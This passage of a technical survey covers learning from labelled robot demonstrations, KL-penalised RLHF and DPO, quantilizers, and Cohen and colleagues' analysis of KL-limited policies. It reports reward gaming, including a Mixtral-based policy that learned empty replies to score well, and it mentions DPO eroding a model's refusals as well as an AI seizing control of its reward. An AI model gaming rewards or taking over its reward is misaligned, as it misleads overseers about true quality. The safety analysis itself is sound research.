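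ALIGN predicts the label directly. It trains a classifier on pairs of frames from the same demonstration to predict whether the second comes more than 30 frames after the first. On a new episode, the classifier compares each frame with the one 50 frames earlier. If the robot has paused or undone its work, the frames look too close together or out of order, so the label is negative. ALIGN also feeds the label into every layer of the network that generates the movements.

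The researchers trained on 100 clean episodes and 100 that included deliberate mistakes and retries, all of which ended in success. An ARX X5 robot had to stack three bowls, and a Franka robot had to hang a key on a hook. The table gives success rates over 30 trials. The χ₀-style labels estimate progress from pairs of frames and then apply a cut-off.

| Training | How the policy receives the label | Bowls | Key |
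|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, clean episodes | No label | 46.7% | 6.7% |
| Cloning, all episodes | No label | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| RECAP-style labels | Text | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| χ₀-style labels | Text | 56.7% | 33.3% |
| ALIGN's labels | Text | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| ALIGN's labels | Every layer | 90.0% | 56.7% |

On the bowls, the full method had 27 successes and the best earlier labels had 17, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. The separate contributions of better labels and stronger input are less certain with so few trials, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The RECAP-style version also labelled the top 70% of frames positive, while RECAP's appendix gives 30% to 40%, so the comparison doesn't test RECAP at its own settings.

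A separate experiment supports the claim that policies can ignore text. A single policy trained on three tasks, with a written instruction for each, never managed to hang the key or unscrew a bottle cap. When every layer also received the identity of the task, the policy hung the key in 50.0% of attempts and unscrewed the cap in 73.3%.

On a third robot, which had to open a wardrobe door, a policy cloned from all the episodes succeeded in 34% of 50 trials. Deleting the 5.7% of frames that ALIGN's classifier labelled negative raised this to 76%, and keeping them with their labels raised it to 86%. Most of the gain therefore came from identifying a small number of bad frames. Keeping those frames instead of deleting them added five successes, which could be chance, though the labelled policy was also faster, taking 43 seconds per success instead of 51.

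### Learning from a robot's own attempts

ALIGN's training episodes all ended well, but a working robot also records failures. *Learning from Mixed-Quality Deployment Experience for Robot Manipulation* (Ren, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents PACL, a method that uses such records without human corrections. PACL scores sequences of eight actions with a critic trained much like IQL's, except that the critic must also predict how the scene will change. This prediction task provides a training signal at every step, although the only reward comes at the end.

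PACL labels the top 40% of sequences good and the bottom 40% bad, and leaves the uncertain middle unlabelled. It always labels human demonstrations good. When the policy is used, it proposes 12 good sequences and the critic chooses one.

In simulation, the researchers trained a policy on 200 demonstrations of each task, recorded 500 of the policy's attempts, and trained it further on both. The table gives success rates over 250 trials. SSDF clones the useful parts of failed attempts, and IDQL uses a critic to choose among the actions of a cloned policy.

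| Method | Can | Transport | Square | Tool hanging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 88.0% | 84.0% | 78.8% | 46.4% |
| Cloning everything | 93.6% | 88.0% | 80.8% | 70.0% |
| Cloning demonstrations and successes | 94.8% | 89.2% | 86.8% | 78.0% |
| SSDF | 98.4% | 92.0% | 88.4% | 81.2% |
| IDQL | 91.6% | 90.0% | 83.6% | 58.8% |
| PACL | 98.4% | 96.0% | 93.2% | 82.8% |

Simply cloning the demonstrations and successes gives much of the improvement, and SSDF performs almost as well as PACL on two tasks. On a real Franka arm, PACL raised success from 84% to 100% at picking up a cup and from 64% to 84% at moving a spoon, with 25 trials each.

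PACL's critic needed failures as well as successes because, as with the expert logs described earlier, successes alone gave it too little information about mistakes. With demonstrations and 100 successful attempts, PACL scored 77.6% on Square, below the original policy. Adding 50 failures raised the score to 88.0%.

The critic remains a weak point. When Ren and colleagues used it only to choose among the original policy's proposals on Transport, success fell from 89.2% with four candidates to 80.4% with 16. With a conventional critic, success fell from 79.2% to 58.8%. More candidates give the critic more chances to pick one it overrates.

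PACL also labels by Q instead of advantage, which mixes the quality of an action with the quality of the situation. In successful Square attempts, Q and the state's value correlated at 0.994. After a robot drops a part, even the best recovery may get a "bad" label. With a single proposal, training on Q labels scored 91.2% and training on advantage labels scored 88.8%, a difference of six trials in 250, so the evidence for preferring Q is slight.

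### What failed actions can teach

If a robot approaches an object well and then drops it, the recording still accurately shows what those movements did. *PAVE* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the policy network to predict compressed future camera images from every valid record, including failures. A separate critic labels the best 30% of action sequences positive and the rest negative. The critic never trains on the episodes it labels, which prevents it from memorising their outcomes. When the robot is in use, the policy always receives the positive label.

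They also tested directly whether to keep the poor actions. All three versions in the table learn to predict from the same records and differ only in how they learn to act. LIBERO-Plus varies simulated tasks in ways such as camera, lighting and layout, and RoboTwin tests two-armed robots in randomised scenes.

| Treatment of the poor actions | LIBERO-Plus | RoboTwin |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned without labels | 81.6% | 39.8% |
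| Left out | 83.4% | 41.9% |
| Kept with a negative label | 87.0% | 45.2% |

Training with the labelled poor actions scored 3.6 and 3.3 percentage points higher than training without them. The results average five training runs that varied by about one point, so they are better evidence that negative examples help than the wardrobe test is. On a real two-armed robot, PAVE succeeded in 92.0% of pouring attempts, against 84.7% for a control. Both used quality labels, so the difference comes from how PAVE predicts the future.

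Training on labelled failures can also make a policy worse. In *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained the robot model π0 on simulated plug insertion, where almost half the demonstrations failed. It succeeded in 47.7% of attempts when trained only on the successful demonstrations, but in 30.0% when trained on all of them with a reward label. For packing a drawer, the rates were 67.5% and 50.8%. One likely reason is that a label for the whole episode marks the good moves in a failed attempt as bad.

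VINE uses failures only to train a planner that estimates whether each step will succeed, while the part that moves the arm learns from successes. It reached 61.1% on plugs and 75.2% on drawers, compared with 50.0% and 66.3% when the planner was trained without failures.

*Potential-Guided Flow Matching for Vision-Language-Action Policy Improvement* (Mei, He and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar separation inside one network. It gives good actions more weight when training the policy but weights all records equally when training the estimate of success, because giving failures less weight would make that estimate overconfident. On five real two-armed robot tasks, the method succeeded in 35.4% of attempts, compared with 32.6% for IDQL and 24.6% for a policy cloned from successes.

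### When asking for a good action fails

Even a few wrong labels do a lot of damage when good actions are rare. Suppose the handle grip is the only good action in the mug log, but a random one in ten labels is wrong.

| Labels | Rim | Body | Handle | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0% | 0% | 100% | 4.00 |
| 10% wrong, g = 1 | 50% | 18% | 32% | 2.14 |
| 10% wrong, g = 2 | 14% | 5% | 81% | 3.48 |

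Rim grips are so common in the log that the few with wrong labels outnumber the handle grips with correct ones. Guidance helps because it amplifies the difference in how often each grip gets the label. If the handle made up only 0.5% of the log, the policy would choose it 4% of the time at g = 1 and 29% of the time at g = 2.

Guidance makes the critic's consistent errors worse. If the critic overrates a loose handle every time, a higher g makes the policy use that handle more. Labels based on what happened next can also favour lucky actions, as return weighting does. Gu, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *ProgressFlip* that progress models trained only on expert demonstrations overrate real failures, which could affect ALIGN's classifier. They use the moment when a human takes over as a label that needs no extra annotation, treating the robot's preceding actions as failing and the human's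 as progress. They then use the resulting scores as cloning weights, and their policy cleared a table in 90.0% of attempts, against 6.7% for ordinary cloning.

A label with two values also doesn't identify the best of the good actions. If the top 40% of actions count as good, the policy imitates a typical action from that group. A stricter cut-off raises the standard but leaves fewer examples. Amin and colleagues counted only about 10% of the data as positive for T-shirts and shorts, where policies trained on the demonstrations were reliable but slow. Finer labels can reduce success, as they did when three levels of quality lowered ALIGN's success at hanging keys from 56.7% to 33.3%.

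A policy may be asked for a "good" action in a state where the log contains none. If every recorded action after a spill made things worse, for example, the policy must extrapolate from other states. Amin and colleagues found that strong guidance has a similar risk, because it pushes movements towards the limits of what the policy learned and can make the robot overly aggressive. They therefore rely mainly on the cut-off and use g between about 1.5 and 2.5 where guidance helps. RECAP can get good actions that nobody has recorded only if the robot practises more or an expert steps in.

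## Language models held close to a reference model

Developers use the same imitation penalty when they turn a language model into an assistant. The model first learns to predict text and then to imitate good answers. Further training moves it towards answers that people prefer, while the KL penalty keeps it near a frozen copy of itself saved before this stage. This copy, the reference model π_ref, takes the place of the behaviour policy.

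A prompt is a state and a complete response is an action, so each episode has a single decision. Each entry in the preference data contains a prompt, two responses and a record of which response somebody preferred. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) describes the usual set-up, in which the reference model writes both responses, so it supplies the logged actions as well as the target of the penalty. A developer can calculate exactly how likely the reference model is to give any response, whereas a hospital has to estimate how its doctors choose treatments.

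Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins by fitting a reward model to the preferences. If r is the reward, the usual assumption is

P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If 90% of people prefer response y₁ to another response, the reward of y₁ is higher by log 9, or about 2.2. The policy then generates new responses during training, and the reward model scores them. People don't judge these responses, so the reward model's errors go uncorrected, like a critic's errors on a fixed log. The best policy is again the KL solution, which scales each response's probability under the reference model by exp(r/τ).

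### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. Solving the KL formula for the reward gives

r(y) = τ·log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + τ·log Z

Papers on language models usually write β for τ. Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when the two rewards are subtracted. The remaining term, τ·log(π/π_ref), is the implicit reward. DPO raises the implicit reward of the preferred response y⁺ relative to that of the rejected response y⁻ by minimising

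−log σ(τ·log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − τ·log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)])

Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that the implicit reward is undefined for a response the reference model never gives and unreliable for one it rarely gives. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to one in 100,000 gives the same implicit reward as raising it from 5% to 50%, although users would almost never see the first change.

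DPO also controls only the relative probability of the two responses. Suppose both start at 10%, and training lowers the preferred one to 5% and the rejected one to 1%. The loss falls because the preferred response is now five times as likely as the rejected one. But the preferred response is less likely than before, and the 14 percentage points the two have lost have moved to other responses, which may not appear in the log. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this likelihood displacement and describes a case from earlier research. Gemma-2B, a small model, at first refused to explain how terrorists could infiltrate a government agency, but after DPO it could comply, because training had moved probability away from refusals.

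The penalty in DPO does not reliably keep the policy close to the reference model either. If each pair has a single judgement, the loss keeps falling as the difference in implicit reward grows, so training has no natural stopping point at any value of τ. Raheja and Pochhi explain that DPO enforces the KL penalty only at the ideal solution, not during training. A variant called IPO replaces the loss with a squared error that targets a fixed difference of 1.

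### Answers the reference model rarely gives

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and 90% of people prefer A to B. The table shows how often the exact KL solution gives answer A.

| Reference model's share for A | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 98.8% | 99.98% |
| 1% | 8.3% | 45% | 98.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.8% | 40% |

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) treats the gap between these figures and 90% as a bias. At τ = 1, the policy reproduces people's preferences only if the reference model is evenly split, and the paper finds the same problem with other divergences in the same family. The mismatch is a fault if the policy should reflect how people's opinions are divided, but for a factual question it would be better for the policy to give the right answer every time.

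The data make the problem worse because, if the reference model writes both responses in a pair, an answer it gives 0.01% of the time appears in only about one pair in 5,000.

Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue that a common way of building small assistants runs into this problem. Developers often train a small model on a larger one's output (distillation) and then align it with people's preferences. Distillation tends to lose rare behaviour, so the small model seldom produces the wanted response, and the penalty discourages any increase in it. Cha and Cho recommend aligning the larger model before distilling it.

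DPO's gradient on such pairs doesn't vanish at the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are identical and the gradient's weight, σ(−z), is 0.5. Part of their argument is that DPO hardly learns from these pairs because its gradient vanishes, which isn't true at this stage. The weight does become small later. If the reference model gives the rejected response 1,000 times as often as the preferred one, and τ = 0.7 as in their language-model experiments, the weight has dropped to 0.008 by the time the policy gives the two responses equally often. Learning therefore slows down just before the preferred response overtakes the other.

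They first compared aligning before distilling with the reverse order, using points in a plane. The true distribution had eight clusters, the larger model had six and the distilled one had three or four. The reward was highest at the centre of one cluster. Over 20 runs per setting, aligning first generally gave higher rewards and more consistent results, both with DPO and with two RLHF algorithms. The models distilled first still did worse when trained for longer.

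In their language-model experiment, Cha and Cho used the SmolLM2 family and either aligned a 360-million-parameter model and then distilled it, or aligned a 135-million-parameter model they had already distilled. Aligning first again gave higher rewards, averaged over three runs. This supports their advice to align before distilling, but it is weaker evidence about rare behaviour. The larger model may simply have been easier to train, and the reward favoured text to which another distilled model assigned high probability, so the target text was typical rather than rare.

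In *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, Wu and Echarghaoui (2025) trained a policy with 0.5 billion parameters seven times, changing only the reference model, which ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Six of the seven reference models worked well, and the researchers concluded that the choice matters little because most of the learning comes from the preference pairs. However, they measured how often the policy ranked the preferred response in a pair above the other. They did not evaluate the text it generated. A policy can rank a good answer above a worse one and still almost never produce it, so their result doesn't contradict Cha and Cho's.

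### Using several reference models

Wu and Echarghaoui found that using a mixture of reference models didn't help, even though one model may produce correct answers that another doesn't. On one dataset, DPO with any of the six good reference models beat every mixture they tried. On the other, only one mixture did better, and by a small margin.

The way KL penalties combine may explain this. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* proves that a weighted sum of KL penalties is equivalent to one penalty towards the weighted geometric mean of the reference models. If two equally weighted models give an answer 10% and 0.1% of the time, their geometric mean is 1% before rescaling, while the ordinary average is about 5%. If either model never gives the answer, the geometric mean is zero, so a single reference model can rule out an answer. This is the opposite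 of the broader perspective that the paper's approach is meant to provide. An older approximation, which Wu and Echarghaoui used for some of their mixtures, takes the harmonic mean and gives only 0.2%.

Reversing the divergence so that it averages over the reference model's responses would give the ordinary average instead. Cha and Cho note that developers rarely use this form at scale because it makes training less stable.

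### Biases that survive or grow

If the preferences don't favour either of two answers, the KL solution keeps the reference model's frequencies. Removing the reference model doesn't make training neutral, because for actions of equal length it amounts to using a reference model that treats every action alike. *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a case where a teacher model chooses one action 90% of the time and another 10%, and the preference data contain no information about which is better. Training without a reference model then leads to an even split.

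A bias grows if it also enters the reward. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reviews evidence that annotators favour responses the base model finds likely, even among equally correct ones. More preference data would only measure this taste more accurately. If it adds a·log π_ref(y) to the reward, then the policy for equally good answers becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + a/τ)

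If two such answers have shares of 60% and 40% in the reference model and a = 0.1, the first answer's share rises to 69% at τ = 0.1 and to 92% at τ = 0.02. Weakening the penalty makes this bias worse because it gives the biased reward more influence.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes how overconfidence can arise in a similar way. If the base model's correct answers tend to sound confident, the reward model learns to reward a confident tone, and the policy adopts it more widely. The survey also cites studies that measured narrower political views after RLHF and poorer calibration in GPT-4. Those studies compared models before and after the whole process, so they don't isolate the penalty's contribution.

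The KL penalty equals the average of −log π_ref, which pulls the policy towards the reference model, minus the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its responses are. As one remedy, *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives each part its own weight, so a developer can weaken the pull while keeping responses varied. In the example with answers A and B, where the reference model gives A 1% of the time, halving the weight on the first part at τ = 1 raises A's share from 8% to 47%. The smaller weight also makes rare nonsense more likely.

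### What the penalty protects against

Suppose the reward model overrates a nonsensical response by 5 points, and the reference model gives that response one time in a million. At τ = 1, the policy gives it about 0.015% of the time. At τ = 0.25, the policy gives it almost every time. The penalty keeps the nonsense rare as long as τ is well above 5/log(1,000,000), or about 0.36.

Errors of this kind are common enough to affect the whole course of training. Raheja and Pochhi describe a typical pattern in which the reward model's score keeps rising as the policy moves away from the reference model, while the true quality of the responses peaks and then falls. Without a penalty for moving away, the ideal policy would always give the single highest-scoring response.

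The penalty also preserves abilities that the reward model doesn't measure. Preference data about polite answers contain little about arithmetic or grammar, but a policy that stays close to a competent reference model keeps most of that model's ability in both. Wu and Echarghaoui regard the reference model mainly as a way to keep the language coherent.

A KL penalty also helps with later data collection. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under this penalty, a policy that scores nearly as well as the best one must also cover the best one's responses, so its output is useful for further learning. Without a penalty, two policies could earn nearly the same reward and have no responses in common. The guarantee is useful only when the penalty is strong. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a shortfall of 0.1, the bound on the coverage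 measure is 1.9 at τ = 1 but about 500 million at τ = 0.1.

### Quantilizers

A KL penalty limits the average departure from the reference model, which still allows a very large increase in the probability of one rare action. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a stricter rule, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer ranks the actions of a base policy by estimated value and samples from the best fraction q in proportion to the base policy's probabilities. With the mug log and q = 0.1, the best tenth consists of the handle grips (5% of the log) and an equal share of body grips. The quantilizer uses each type of grip half the time, for an average value of 3, compared with 1.4 for the operators.

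The safety guarantee has a short proof. Actions outside the best fraction get probability zero, and the rest get at most their base probability D(a) divided by q. If c(a) is the harm an action causes, and no harm is negative, then

expected harm = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ [D(a)/q]·c(a) = (1/q) · the base policy's expected harm

where Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability. The proof doesn't require anyone to know which actions are harmful. If people choose a disastrous action once in 100,000 decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses one at most once in 1,000, even if all the disastrous actions rank in the top 1%. A policy that simply maximises estimated value might choose one every time.

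This quantilizer's KL divergence from the base policy is at most log 100, or 4.6. Other policies with that much divergence can make individual actions more than 100 times as likely. In the earlier two-action example, one action became 500 times as likely with a divergence of about 2.8.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no rule gives a better guarantee than quantilization when unmeasured effects can be very harmful but not very beneficial. If they can also be very beneficial, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee. For example, half the demonstrated actions might have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000. These effects average to zero, but the half with the higher estimated value could be the harmful half.

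Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards, such as rewarding the Hopper robot for leaning forward. The quantilizers cloned the demonstrations that scored best on the flawed reward, so they amounted to percentile cloning with the wrong reward. In all three tasks, they did better than policies trained to maximise that reward. The strictest quantilizer did much better on Hopper than a policy that cloned every demonstration, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than such a policy on the other two tasks.

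The guarantee also weakens over repeated decisions. If a disaster requires ten particular choices in a row, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that makes each choice separately could make the disaster ten billion times as likely. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. It also asks where a trustworthy base policy would come from.

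### Close to the imitator but far from the people

For language models, the base policy is a model trained to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that a policy can stay close to this model and still behave unlike the people it imitates.

In their simplest example, the trusted people never take a certain action, but the imitator, having seen limited data, gives it a probability of 1%. The KL divergence from the people to the imitator is only 0.01, so the imitator looks excellent. A policy identical to the imitator has a divergence of 0 from it but an infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes does something they never do. This is possible because KL divergence, unlike ordinary distances, doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Training penalises an imitator heavily for missing what people do and only lightly for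 adding things they don't.

The main theorem concerns situations that have never occurred before. Past data don't settle how people would act in one, so a careful imitator must assign some probability to every simple pattern of behaviour. "From now on, do whatever earns the most reward" is simple in this sense because a short program can describe it. If the description adds 20 bits to a program that imitates people, the imitator gives the pattern a relative weight of at least 2⁻²⁰. A policy can then switch to the pattern permanently with a total divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats, regardless of how long it continues or how safely the people behaved.

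More data about people barely helps. It affects the bound only through how hard new situations are to describe. That difficulty increases as familiar situations accumulate, but Cohen and colleagues prove that it grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

They looked for the same effect in Mixtral, an open language model released in 2023. Mixtral wrote a conversation between a teacher and a student, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning took over the teacher's part. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1. The researchers built the policy so that its total KL divergence from Mixtral over a 256-token conversation could not exceed a budget of 10 or 20. (A token is a word or part of one.)

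With a budget of 20, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, and each of its empty replies earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came at the beginning, because once a conversation contained several empty turns, the original Mixtral was also likely to produce more of them. With a budget of 10, the teacher sent empty replies less consistently. GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts and preferred the original Mixtral to the budget-10 policy 85% of the time and to the budget-20 policy 89% of the time.

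A KL budget of 10 lets the policy always do something that Mixtral would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the policy was further from people than from Mixtral. They are guessing, because they didn't measure how often this happens in Mixtral's training data. But the experiment is direct evidence that a rare tendency of the reference model can dominate the policy's behaviour under a KL limit that looks strict, at 0.04 per token.

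The same experiment also supports using a penalty. GPT-3.5 rated the smaller-budget policy above the larger-budget one 82% of the time, so a tighter limit reduced the damage.

The theorem assumes an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the data and favours the shortest, which no real computer can do. The result matters for safety only if earning nearly the maximum reward is harmful, as it would be if the easiest way to earn it were to take control of the reward. The experiment doesn't test that part of the argument, since silence was a simple pattern for reasons other than earning a high reward.

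### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the usual imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps every explanation of people's behaviour that is still reasonably plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose there are two possible actions, and three explanations give the first probabilities of 70%, 65% and 60%, and the second 30%, 35% and 40%. The imitator gives them 60% and 30%, and a person chooses what to do the remaining 10% of the time.

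If the explanations the imitator keeps include the true one, it never gives an action more probability than people do. A policy's divergence from people is then no greater than its divergence from the imitator, so limiting divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from people. The imitator gives zero probability to any action people never take, so no policy within the limit can take it. The imitator is pessimistic about what people would do, whereas the pessimistic learners described earlier are pessimistic about the value of actions with few records.

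The imitator asks for help often in unfamiliar situations, and less often as it learns. The sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking is finite even over unlimited time, so it can't keep asking frequently forever. But in an extreme case, the explanations may disagree so much that the imitator can't act without a person.

Nobody has found a practical way to build this imitator for a large language model, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the set of explanations, but hesitate to rely on such a group where mistakes could be catastrophic, because every model might miss the same possibility.
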